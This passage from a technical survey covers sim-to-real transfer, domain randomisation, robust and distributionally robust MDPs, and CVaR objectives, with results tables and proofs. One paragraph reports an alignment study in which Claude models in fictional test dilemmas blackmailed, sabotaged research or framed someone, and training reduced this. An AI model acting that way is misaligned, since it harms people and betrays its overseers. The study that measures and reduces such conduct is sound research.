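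Studies of moving from simulation to reality usually isolate the cause of a result, but few show how reliable the result is. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 papers, 43 of which were about this move. In 34 of the 43, the compared conditions differed only in the component under study, but only three of these also reported how much the results varied between trials or training runs. He and Xu found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims.

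### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Many VLAs start from a model trained on pictures and text from the web. According to He and Xu, this pretraining helps most with recognising objects and understanding instructions, and least with dynamics, contact and low-level control, because web data contain no force measurements. VLAs still need robot data, and if those data come from a simulator, the sim-to-real gap returns.

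Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, measured the effect of randomisation in more than 10,000 trials on a physical two-armed robot. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations of each of five tasks. The training sets differed in which features of the scene varied from one demonstration to the next. The real tests used different table textures, lighting, objects, distracting clutter and object positions, and no policy had trained on real data. The table gives the percentage of real trials that succeeded, with the average over the tasks in the last column.

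| Varied in training | Click bell | Place cup | Hammer block | Stack bowls | Two bottles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Clutter on the table | 3.1 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Lighting | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 31.5 | 7.3 | 12.9 |
| Wall and table textures | 11.5 | 10.2 | 2.7 | 40.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| Camera position | 23.5 | 17.5 | 4.6 | 42.3 | 16.2 | 20.8 |
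| Table height | 36.9 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 49.6 | 15.4 | 26.6 |
| All five | 49.7 | 41.0 | 11.5 | 63.1 | 23.8 | 37.8 |

Varying the geometry of the scene helped more than varying its appearance. A plausible reason is that a camera or table in a laboratory never sits exactly where the simulator puts it, and even a small offset sends the gripper to the wrong place. The policy trained with all five features varied did best at every task, so the gains from different features added up to some extent. It still failed in most real trials. It hit the block with the hammer in 49 per cent of trials in unfamiliar simulated scenes, but in only 11.5 per cent of trials on the real robot.

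A much smaller experiment gave similar results. *AffordSim* (2026) tested several policies trained in simulation on placing a real banana on a plate, with ten trials per setting. Pi 0.5, another VLA, succeeded five times when training varied backgrounds, lighting and object positions. It succeeded three times without varied backgrounds and once without varied positions.

Jin and colleagues also compared drawing the scene's features once per episode with redrawing them at every simulation step. Redrawing the camera position at every step raised the average real-world success rate from 20.8 to 26.7 per cent, and redrawing the textures raised it from 15.4 to 21.0 per cent. Lighting made almost no difference. OpenVLA-OFT chooses its actions from the current image and instruction, so it does not need the context to stay constant. A policy that infers the context from its history, like SPARC's,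 might do worse with such training, because earlier steps carry no information about a context that is redrawn at every step.

In a further test, they gave the simulator extreme values for gravity, friction and bounciness. Real-world success fell, but by less than when they lowered the quality of the simulated images. This result may be specific to tasks like these five, which mostly consist of picking up and placing rigid objects, and would be surprising for a walking robot.

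All these policies learned by imitation. To test reinforcement learning, Jin and colleagues changed the model's output layer, retrained it on unvaried demonstrations, and then let it practise in simulation with a reward for success. Real-world success averaged 5.6 per cent before practice, 33.4 per cent after practice in an unvaried simulator, and 42.8 per cent after practice in a randomised one. Randomisation added 9.4 points, so most of the improvement came from practice itself, possibly because a practising policy has to deal with its own mistakes, which demonstrations leave out. The results have no error margins, so small differences between settings mean little, but the main effects are large and appear in nearly every task.

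### How broadly to randomise

Wide randomisation ranges weaken the theoretical guarantee and also make training harder. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, had trouble with both too little and too much randomisation on a laboratory cart that has to swing a hanging pendulum upright and balance it.

Balancing needed no randomisation. A policy trained in a single accurate simulation kept the real pendulum upright even when someone tapped it up to about 14 degrees off vertical. The first swing-up policy, trained in the same way, broke the cart's plastic wheel in under two seconds. It had learned to change the motor voltage abruptly, for instance from −6.5 to 9.1 volts within 0.02 seconds, which carried no penalty in simulation. Xu and Tran then added a filter that smooths the commands and trained new policies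 with different amounts of randomisation. The simulated scores in the table come from tests with strong noise in the measurements and commands. In the randomised cases shown, the randomisation ranges widened gradually at the start of training.

| Randomised in training | Reached upright in simulation | Real cart |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82 or 83 of 100 runs | Failed |
| Three motor parameters, ±5% | 100 of 100 | Succeeded |
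| The same three and hinge damping, ±10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| All physical parameters, ±10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |

The successful policy usually took 15 to 40 seconds to bring the real pendulum to a stable upright position. One of the policies with broader randomisation swung it for 200 seconds without getting there. Tests without noise did not reveal this problem, since every policy in the table reached the upright position in all 100 runs. When training used the full ranges from the first episode, with four parameters randomised by 10 per cent, the policy never reached the upright position even in a noiseless simulation. In that case training failed to find a good policy for the distribution, so the result is not evidence against the objective itself.

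The study shows that some randomisation can help on hardware and that more can hurt, but it does not show which change was responsible. The successful case differs from the others in the choice of parameters, the width of the ranges and, in one comparison, the speed of widening. The training program for that case had fixed settings, so Xu and Tran could not repeat it without randomisation or without gradual widening. They describe their results as evidence from a limited campaign.

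A conventional controller can share the control task with a learned policy. In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) tested this on a bench that imitates a car's powertrain, where play between the gears causes jolts when the driving force changes abruptly. They compared a conventional model-based controller, a policy trained with six physical parameters randomised by up to 50 per cent either way, and a combination of the two approaches. In the combination, a policy trained under the same randomisation adds a limited correction to the conventional controller's command. The numbers are tracking errors, so lower is better, and those for learned policies are averages over five training runs.

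| Controller | Simulation, extreme parameters | Bench, standard play | Bench, 50% more play |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.600 | 0.739 | 1.119 |
| Calculated from the model | 1.670 | 0.263 | 0.369 |
| Randomised policy | 1.478 | 0.400 | 0.546 |
| Both combined | 1.091 | 0.234 | 0.361 |

The randomised policy beat the calculated controller at the extremes of the simulated ranges but lost to it on the bench. Yonezawa and colleagues suspect that the ranges were too broad for the policy to learn to compensate for each uncertainty, and that the real motor had friction that the simulator lacked. The combination did best on the bench in both settings, although it led the calculated controller by only about 2 per cent in the setting with more play. Yonezawa and colleagues also prove that the learned correction cannot destabilise the system if disturbances and model errors are bounded. They tested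 no policy trained without randomisation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the randomised policy's poor bench result was due to randomisation and how much to reinforcement learning in general.

These results support modelling what can be measured, randomising the uncertainty that remains, and letting the policy adapt to the rest from its history. He and Xu also recommend this approach as a starting point.

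### Tool-using language models

A language-model agent sends requests to software tools, such as a calendar or a database, without knowing in advance whether a tool will respond or whether its description is accurate. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats these hidden conditions like the friction and mass of a simulated robot. It alters 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks in 22 ways, each based on a documented failure. In one such failure, a user's typing error ended up in the name of the requested tool and crashed the program. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name and the agent software froze.

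The alterations fall into four groups, named after the parts of a partially observable MDP. The table describes each group and gives the accuracy, in percentage points, that a 3-billion-parameter model lost under it. The last two columns compare ordinary reinforcement learning with the randomised training described below.

| Group | What changes | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, randomised training |
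|---|---|---|---|
| Observation (4 types) | Typing errors, reworded requests and tool descriptions | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Action (6) | An added wrong tool, usually with the same name as the right one | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Reward (6) | Misleading tool names and statements about cost or speed | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Transition (6) | The first call fails, for example through a timeout or a server error | 31.5 | 23.1 |

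The pattern was similar across 21 models. Noisy text lowered scores by less than 5 points, while misleading descriptions lowered them by about 40 on average and failed calls by about 30. Larger models were more accurate on unaltered tasks but not reliably more robust. For example, failed calls lowered the score of Qwen3-32B by 37.7 points and that of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 29.3.

The randomised training, ToolRL-DR, adapts an existing method called ToolRL, which trains a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for naming the right tool and filling in the right parameters. Zhou and colleagues replaced ToolRL's roughly 4,000 training examples with altered versions, spread evenly over the 16 types in the first three groups, and kept the starting model, the code and all other settings the same. They left out failed calls because these arise only when a tool runs, and the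 training examples are fixed texts.

Average accuracy on the altered tasks rose from 40.4 to 46.3 per cent, close to the 47.6 and 47.0 per cent of two specialised models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and below the 50.2 per cent of OpenAI's o4-mini. The training did not measurably harm performance on unaltered tasks, where accuracy was 63.8 per cent before and 64.3 after, but each figure has a margin of 6.5 points, so a loss of a few points is possible. A version that kept half of the original examples scored 65.8 per cent on unaltered tasks and 46.1 on altered ones, so mixing in clean data barely reduced robustness.

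The improvement on failed calls is the most interesting result, because the model had never trained on them. After an error message, the model trained in the ordinary way often told the user that the tool had failed. It made no second call in 380 of 1,194 such tests, and a wrong one in 428. With randomised training, it made no second call in about 240 tests and a wrong one in about 462. The model tried again more often, and some of the additional attempts were correct. The benchmark gives full credit for calling the right tool again, whatever the error was. Trying again helps after a timeout but not when the user lacks permission, so part of this gain may not carry over to real use.

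In another test of transfer, Zhou and colleagues left misleading descriptions out of training. Accuracy on tasks with such descriptions still rose from 18.8 to 23.0 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent when training included them. Randomising other features therefore brought more than a third of the benefit of training on misleading descriptions directly. By contrast, training on added tools with duplicate names did not reduce the loss in accuracy from those tools at all. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a model of this size lacks the capacity for that problem.

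The error margins account only for the choice of test tasks, not for variation between training runs. The method has been tried only on a model with 3 billion parameters and on short tasks with a single request each, so it is unknown whether the method helps larger models or agents that make dozens of calls in a row.

### Alignment training and unfamiliar situations

Language models trained to behave ethically can also meet situations unlike those in their training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in fictional dilemmas that tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of the tests. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas with acceptable responses lowered this to 15 per cent, and responses that also reasoned about ethics lowered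 it to about 3 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. With 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this text, the model did as well on the dilemmas as with 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and it had the best overall result in the audits. In another experiment, they added unused tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety exercises, and behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster. The paper mainly compares kinds of training text, so it is related evidence about generalisation rather than an experiment in domain randomisation.

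## Robust Markov decision processes

Domain randomisation requires a distribution over contexts, and the policy with the best average can do badly in a context that the distribution rarely produces. A robust MDP needs no distribution. The designer names an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ of transition functions, and a policy's score is its return under the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ R(\pi,P).$$

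As before, $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected discounted return, and $\pi$ may depend on the history. Researchers often describe the minimum as the move of an adversary who knows the policy and picks the $P$ that gives it the lowest return. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, trace the problem to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Its modern form comes from two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, which extended the standard MDP algorithm to the worst case.

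### The robust Bellman equation

That algorithm, value iteration, rests on the Bellman equation. In an ordinary MDP, the value of a state under the best policy satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

Value iteration starts from any guess for $V$, computes the right-hand side for every state, takes the result as its new guess, and repeats.

To extend this to the worst case, we fix a memoryless policy and consider the adversary's problem, which is also an MDP. The states are the same, the adversary's action in each state is a choice of next-state probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Every MDP of this kind has an optimal memoryless plan, so the adversary loses nothing by making one fixed choice per state. Together these choices form a transition function, which the adversary may use only if it belongs to $\mathcal P$. Rectangularity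 guarantees that separate choices for each state always combine into a member of $\mathcal P$.

Suppose the adversary may choose separately for every state and action, and let $\mathcal P(s,a)$ be the next-state distributions available after action $a$ in state $s$. The robust Bellman equation is then

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

Robust value iteration applies the right-hand side repeatedly, and it converges for the same reason as the ordinary version. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state, then for each $P$ the brackets differ by at most $\gamma d$, because the sum is an average of values. The minimum over $P$ and the maximum over $a$ then also differ by at most $\gamma d$. Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most $\gamma$, so all guesses approach the same solution.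 With $\gamma=0.9$, 44 sweeps reduce the error to less than one per cent of its initial value.

Grand-Clément points out that this convergence does not depend on rectangularity. If the set is not rectangular, the iteration still converges to some $V$, but the equation uses only the separate lists $\mathcal P(s,a)$ and leaves out any link between them. $V$ is therefore the worst-case value for a larger set that allows every combination of entries from these lists. It is a lower bound on what the best policy can guarantee for the original set, and the bound can be very loose.

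### Kinds of rectangular set

An $(s,a)$-rectangular set is a product over all pairs of state and action, $\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P(s,a)$. An $s$-rectangular set is a product over states only, $\mathcal P=\prod_s\mathcal P(s)$, where each element of $\mathcal P(s)$ fixes the transition probabilities for all actions in state $s$ together. Ou and Bi explain that the adversary in effect sees the agent's action before choosing the probabilities if the set is $(s,a)$-rectangular, but has to choose them before seeing the action if the set is $s$-rectangular.

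An example adapted from Grand-Clément makes the difference concrete. An agent stands at a fork with two doors. One leads to a room with a reward of 1, the other to an empty room, and from either room the agent returns to the fork. With $\gamma=0.9$, always picking the right door gives a return of 4.74. An adversary who sees the choice first can make every choice wrong, so the return is 0. Against one who must commit first, an agent that picks at random gets half the maximum, 2.37. Optimal policies for $s$-rectangular sets may therefore have to randomise, and the Bellman equation becomes

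$$V(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P(s)}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

Memory can improve on this. If the set contains only the two models "left is good" and "right is good", an agent can pick a door at random, see what is behind it, and choose the good room from then on. Its worst-case return is 4.29. But if the designer adds all the intermediate models, in which the left door leads to the reward with some probability $p$ on each visit and the right door with probability $1-p$, the adversary can pick $p=\tfrac12$. Both doors are then equally good, so the agent has nothing useful to learn, and the best worst-case return falls back to 2.37. Grand-Clément proves that if an $s$-rectangular set is closed and convex (it contains all mixtures of its members), some memoryless policy is optimal among all policies. Under these assumptions,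 memory cannot improve the optimal worst-case return, even if it would help the agent identify a hidden context.

In an $r$-rectangular set, a small number $r$ of shared factors generates all the transitions:

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_i(s,a)\,w_i,\qquad w_i\in\mathcal W_i.$$

Each factor $w_i$ is a distribution over next states, the weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known, and the adversary chooses each factor separately. Changing one factor alters the transitions in every state where its weight is nonzero. In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved that only $(s,a)$- and $s$-rectangular sets can be solved by Bellman equations for all rewards. Bellman equations also work for $r$-rectangular sets if the reward does not depend on the next state.

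### A fixed context under a rectangular adversary

A hidden context such as friction affects many states at once and stays the same throughout the episode. A rectangular set breaks this link.

Suppose a courier robot can follow a two-step route or leave its parcel at a depot. The recipient waits at the first address in context L and at the second in context R. The route therefore gives a reward of 1 at the first step in L, or at the second step in R, and 0 at the other step. The depot gives a reward of 0.8 in both contexts, and there is no discounting. The route's return is 1 in both contexts, so its worst-case return is also 1 and the robot should take it.

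The robust Bellman equation gives a different answer. It is solved backwards, using the worst context for each step separately. The worst context is L for the second step and R for the first, so each step is worth 0. The whole route is then worth 0, and the robot goes to the depot. It gives up 0.2 in every context that can occur to guard against an impossible case in which the recipient is at neither address.

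The damage can be greater when the agent needs its memory. In the scalar system $x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t$ with $a=\pm1.1$, a fixed rule that used the previous state stabilised both versions. If the adversary may choose the sign of $a$ again in every state, after seeing the action, the next state has size

$$\max\big(|1.1x_t+u_t|,\ |1.1x_t-u_t|\big)\ \ge\ 1.1\,|x_t|.$$

Under the rectangular model, no controller can stop the state from growing by at least 10 per cent a step, even though one line of control code solves the actual problem.

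The rectangular solution is correct if the context can change at every step, as it might for a robot that keeps moving between pavement and grass. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls an adversary static if it picks one transition function in advance and dynamic if it picks again as the episode unfolds. Bellman equations hold for the dynamic adversary even without rectangularity. When they also hold for the static adversary, the two problems have the same solution.

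### The cost of dropping rectangularity

For a general uncertainty set, even computing the worst-case return of a single policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément presents a proof that uses the problem of deciding whether a map of $n$ towns connected by one-way roads has a tour that visits every town exactly once and returns to its start. No known algorithm solves this problem quickly for all large maps. In the proof, the towns are the states of an MDP with a single action and a reward of 1 for each visit to the starting town. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, and the probabilities must add up to 1 over the roads into each town as well as over the roads out of it. This condition ties all the states together and keeps the average time between visits to the starting town to at most $n$ steps. The adversary tries to make these visits rare, but the return cannot fall below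 $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and the adversary can reach this bound if and only if a full tour exists. A fast method for evaluating policies would therefore also solve the tour problem quickly, which makes policy evaluation NP-hard.

Finding the best policy can be hard even when evaluating one is easy. Suppose the uncertainty set has only two members, such as two possible frictions. A policy can then be evaluated by computing its return under each and taking the lower. Li proved in November 2025 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard even in this case. The proof starts from a list of whole numbers $w_1,\dots,w_n$. At step $t$ the agent goes left or right. In one model, going left incurs a penalty of $w_t$ and going right incurs none, while in the other the penalties are reversed. If a policy doesn't randomise, its worst-case penalty is the larger of two sums, the $w_t$ for the steps where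 it goes left and those for the steps where it goes right. This penalty can be as low as half the total of the list only if the list splits into two parts with equal sums, and deciding whether a list does so is a well-known hard problem.

An agent could achieve half the total without solving the puzzle by tossing a coin at every step. Li's proof for randomised policies therefore adds a second choice at each step, which raises the combined cost under the two models unless the agent commits to one option. Li also built a small example in which one policy has a worst-case cost of 0 and every small change makes it worse, but a quite different policy achieves −1. Methods that improve a policy by small steps, as most deep reinforcement learning does, can get stuck at the first policy.

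The restriction to memoryless policies matters a great deal here. In the example with the list of numbers, an agent with memory can identify its model from the first step and incur no cost afterwards, so its worst-case cost is at most $w_1$. However, Li notes that storing a general history-dependent policy can take space exponential in the episode length.

Some sets without rectangularity may be manageable. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the adversary a single budget $\beta$ for the whole table of transition probabilities: $\|P-\hat P\|_p\le\beta$, where $\hat P$ is the nominal model, meaning the designer's best estimate. They show that the usual hardness proof does not apply to such sets. Their key step is to split the budget into amounts $b(s,a)$, one for each state and action. Any fixed split gives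 an $(s,a)$-rectangular problem with a known solution, so only the search for the worst split remains. The result is

$$\min_{P}R(\pi,P)=R(\pi,\hat P)-\gamma\max_{b,\,k}\frac{\langle k,v\rangle\,\langle d,b\rangle}{1+\gamma\langle k,v_b\rangle}.$$

Here $k$ is the direction in which next-state probabilities shift, $v$ holds the nominal values of the states, and $d$ measures how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. $v_b$ is what the values would be if $b$ were the reward. The formula shows that the adversary gains most by using its budget on the states and actions that the policy uses often, and by moving probability away from the most valuable next states. Algorithms based on the formula clearly outperformed brute-force search, but they assume a budget small enough that no probability becomes negative. A shared budget also describes estimation error better than it describes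 a hidden friction, which moves all the probabilities along a single curve.

### Memory against a fixed adversary

If the adversary must keep to one transition function, an agent that runs long enough can learn which one it is. In *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, Wang and Si (2026) worked out what this implies for agents that maximize long-run average reward per step.

Let $\alpha_P$ be the best average reward that an agent could achieve if it knew $P$. No policy can guarantee more than the smallest $\alpha_P$ in the set, because the adversary can pick that $P$. Suppose a learning algorithm's total shortfall against $\alpha_P$ grows more slowly than time for every $P$. Its shortfall per step then tends to zero, so it achieves an average of $\alpha_P$ under every $P$ and guarantees the smallest one. Any such algorithm is therefore optimal for the worst case, whatever the shape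 of the set, and it requires neither a robust Bellman equation nor knowledge of which $P$ is worst.

The result needs a premise similar to the one behind the guarantees for domain randomisation. Under every $P$ in the set, the agent must be able to travel between all the states that it doesn't eventually leave for good. Otherwise the agent can face the earlier problem of doors that lead to rooms with no exit. Wang and Si show that with two such doors, any policy loses at least half of the achievable reward in one of the two arrangements.

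An agent could also waste its first million steps without lowering its long-run average reward. Wang and Si therefore add up the difference between the rewards received and the guaranteed average. They find that ordinary learning algorithms fall ever further behind under the worst $P$, because they never stop exploring. Under their own policy, the agent begins by assuming the worst model and following the best policy for it, while a statistical test checks whether the observed transitions contradict that model. If they do, the agent switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the current stage. Later stages are longer and have a lower rate of false alarms. The accumulated shortfall stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs.

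With discounting, early mistakes permanently reduce the return. The agent at the fork with two doors loses half of its first reward in expectation, so its worst-case return is 4.29 instead of 4.74. This is still far above the 2.37 of the best memoryless policy.

### Choosing the set from data

In practice, designers usually estimate a nominal model $\hat P$ and include every model within some distance $\sigma$ of it. Two common distances between next-state distributions are total variation and the chi-square divergence:

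$$\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|P(s')-\hat P(s')|,\qquad \chi^2(P,\hat P)=\sum_{s'}\frac{(P(s')-\hat P(s'))^2}{\hat P(s')}.$$

A third is the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far probability has to move.

The choice of distance between distributions determines which errors the agent prepares for. Suppose the nominal model predicts with certainty that a robot's next position is 10 metres from a wall, and a crash reduces the reward by 500. With a total variation radius of 0.05, the adversary can put the robot into the wall with probability 0.05, which reduces the expected reward by 25, because total variation does not depend on how far away the wall is. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.05 metres, it can move a probability of only 0.005 over the 10 metres, which reduces the expected reward by 2.5. With chi-square it cannot cause a crash, since dividing by $\hat P(s')$ rules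 out any next state to which the nominal model gives probability zero. Wasserstein sets therefore suit small physical errors, and chi-square sets suit cases in which the nominal model already gives every possible next state a positive probability.

The minimum in the robust Bellman equation is easy to compute for total variation and chi-square. Under total variation, the adversary moves up to $\sigma$ of probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. Under chi-square, if no probability would become negative, it lowers the expected next value by $\sqrt{\sigma\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}$, where the variance of the next value is taken under the nominal model. In general, both minimums can be computed by searching over a single number, a cap on the values of the next states.

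Data from the real environment can determine the radius. If the set contains the true transition function with probability 95 per cent, then the policy achieves its computed worst-case return or better with at least that probability, because the worst-case return is a lower bound for every transition function in the set.

A rectangular set built in this way needs wider limits for each state-action pair if all the limits are to hold at once. Suppose each action has two possible outcomes and the designer has seen 100 trials of it. Hoeffding's inequality places one unknown probability within 0.14 of its estimate with 95 per cent confidence. For 1,000 state-action pairs to lie within their limits simultaneously at the same confidence level, the radius has to be 0.23. A joint confidence region can instead cover the whole table of probabilities, so that a large error in one entry leaves less room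 for errors in the others. Wang and Si give such regions as a prime example of non-rectangular sets.

All of this covers only the error from limited data. If the trials were run in a simulator, more of them will tighten the set around the simulator's probabilities, which may be wrong. The radius then also has to cover the difference between the simulator and reality, which can be estimated only from real data or engineering judgement.

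### How many samples robustness needs

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the distance used to define a set of environments determines whether learning a policy for the whole set takes more data than learning one for a single environment. In their setting, the learner can sample next states from the nominal environment for any combination of its $S$ states and $A$ actions. It estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, builds an $(s,a)$-rectangular set of radius $\sigma$ around them, and runs robust value iteration. They measure data by the number of samples the learner needs for its policy's worst-case value to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

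Ordinary learning, where the goal is the best value in the nominal environment alone, takes about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For total variation, Shi and colleagues proved that robust learning takes about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\ \sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

and that no method can do better. Earlier upper bounds grew with $S^2$. Robust learning thus never needs more samples than ordinary learning here, and for $\sigma$ above $1-\gamma$ it needs fewer.

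With rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary values can differ between states by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Under total variation, the adversary can send the agent from any state to the worst state with probability $\sigma$ at every step. Good and bad states then share part of their future, so their values can differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\sigma))$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$, this limit is about 9 instead of 100. Errors in the estimated probabilities do less harm when the next states have similar values. Robust learning therefore needs fewer samples in this case because its objective is easier, but it does not solve the ordinary problem with fewer samples and add protection.

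Chi-square sets have the opposite effect. In 2023 Shi and colleagues proved that with $\sigma$ around 1, robust learning needs $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples as ordinary learning. For many other radii their upper and lower bounds were far apart. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives sharper bounds, in which the number of samples grows by a factor of at least about $1+\sigma/(1-\gamma)$ and at most about $1+\max\{\sqrt\sigma,\sigma\}/(1-\gamma)$ relative to ordinary learning. These bounds agree for very small radii and for radii of 1 or more, and otherwise differ by at most a factor of about $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. The lower bound rules out any saving under chi-square. The table shows the factors for $\gamma=0.99$, again without constants and logarithms. The same $\sigma$ describes sets of different sizes in the two columns.

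| Radius $\sigma$ | Samples relative to ordinary learning, total variation | The same, chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 to 11 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 11 to 33 |
| 0.5 | 1/50 | 51 to 72 |

Rare events illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a disastrous next state has a true probability of 0.0001. With $\sigma=1$, a chi-square adversary can raise this to $0.0001+\sqrt{0.0001\cdot0.9999}\approx0.0101$, about a hundred times as much. A learner that draws 1,000 samples will most likely never see the disaster. It then estimates the probability as zero, and every model in its chi-square set gives the disaster zero probability. An error of 0.0001 in the nominal model therefore becomes an error of about 0.01 in the worst case. Under total variation, the adversary adds the same $\sigma$ to the estimate whether it is 0 or 0.0001, so the error does not grow.

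### The charge of excessive caution

Critics object that robust policies guard against environments that will never occur. Much of this caution comes from rectangularity. Kumar and colleagues compare a set with a shared budget to a ball, and the smallest rectangular set around it to a box. In two dimensions the ball fills 79 per cent of the box, but in ten dimensions it fills only 0.25 per cent. The rest of the box lies towards its corners, where many estimates are badly wrong at once, all in the harmful direction. Volume alone is a poor guide to a policy's score, since the adversary needs only one bad model, and distance is a better one. With 100 state-action pairs and a budget measured by Euclidean distance, the corners of the box lie ten times as far from the nominal model as the ball's surface.

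Giving the set more structure can reduce caution, but only if it changes the adversary's best choice. Grand-Clément and colleagues showed that an $r$-rectangular set, in the cases that Bellman equations can solve, gives every policy the same worst-case return as the smallest rectangular set around it. Each factor $w_i$ has a version that makes the average next value $\langle w_i,V\rangle$ lowest, and this version is the worst in every state, so the adversary would choose it everywhere even if it were free to vary its choice. In the two-step route, by contrast, the first step is worst in R and the second in L, so forbidding the switch raises the worst-case return from 0 to 1. Structure reduces caution when different states have different worst contexts, which is also when the Bellman equation fails.

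Another proposal limits how often the adversary may depart from the nominal model. This helps when a policy fails only after several unfavorable transitions. It doesn't help the two-step route, because if L is the nominal context, a single departure at the first step reduces the route's return to 0.

Ou and Bi also review distributionally robust MDPs, in which the adversary chooses a probability distribution over transition functions from a permitted family, and the policy's score is its average under that distribution. The family can directly include statistical information, such as a limit on how likely extreme models are. Other researchers keep the uncertainty set but replace the plain minimum with tail averages, regret or learned adversaries.

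The most direct response is to shrink the uncertainty set by measuring the hidden quantity. A robot designed for any friction coefficient between 0.1 and 0.6 must allow about 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If brake tests in the building narrow the range to between 0.3 and 0.5, it needs only about 0.7 metres. The narrower set still assumes a single friction value for the whole floor, so it adds no impossible combinations of values, but its guarantee holds only where the tests were representative. An oil spill could lower friction well below 0.3, and a robot that had allowed only 0.7 metres to stop would then hit the wall.

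## Objectives between the average and the worst case

A designer who cannot measure the hidden quantity may still have a rough idea of how likely each of its values is. Some objectives fall between the average return, which depends entirely on these probabilities, and the worst-case return, which does not use them.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of contexts. To compute it, one ranks the contexts by the policy's return, keeps the lowest until their probabilities add up to $\alpha$, and averages over those. With $p$ for the distribution of contexts, this equals

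$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\min_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{c\sim q}\big[V(\pi,c)\big]\ :\ q(c)\le \frac{p(c)}{\alpha}\ \text{for every } c\Big\}.$$

An adversary can multiply each context's probability by at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ no probability can rise, so $q=p$ and the CVaR is the average return. As $\alpha$ falls, the adversary can shift more weight to the worst contexts. With finitely many contexts, the CVaR equals the worst-case return once $\alpha$ is no larger than the probability of the worst context.

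In the robot example, driving fast earns 10 on dry floors and −10 on oily ones, while driving slowly earns 4 on either. If 90 per cent of floors are dry, driving fast has a CVaR of $10-2/\alpha$ for any $\alpha$ above 0.1. This is 8 at $\alpha=1$, 6 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0 at $\alpha=0.2$. For $\alpha$ of 0.1 or less, it is −10. Driving slowly always scores 4, so the robot should slow down if $\alpha$ is below one third. At one third, the adversary can triple the share of oily floors to 30 per cent, where the two speeds have the same average return.

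### Training on the worst episodes

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) turned CVaR into a training method, *EPOpt*, by adding one step to the domain randomisation loop. In each iteration, they ran the current policy for one episode in each of 240 newly drawn contexts, ranked the episodes by return, and updated the policy only on the worst fraction $\alpha$.

Training was unstable when $\alpha$ was small from the start, because a policy that learns only from its worst episodes explores too little to find good behaviour. They therefore used $\alpha=1$ for the first 100 iterations and the intended value for the next 100. They tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopper, varying its torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The table gives returns over a grid of these parameters.

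| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with average parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Varied parameters, $\alpha=1$ | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| $\alpha=0.2$ | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
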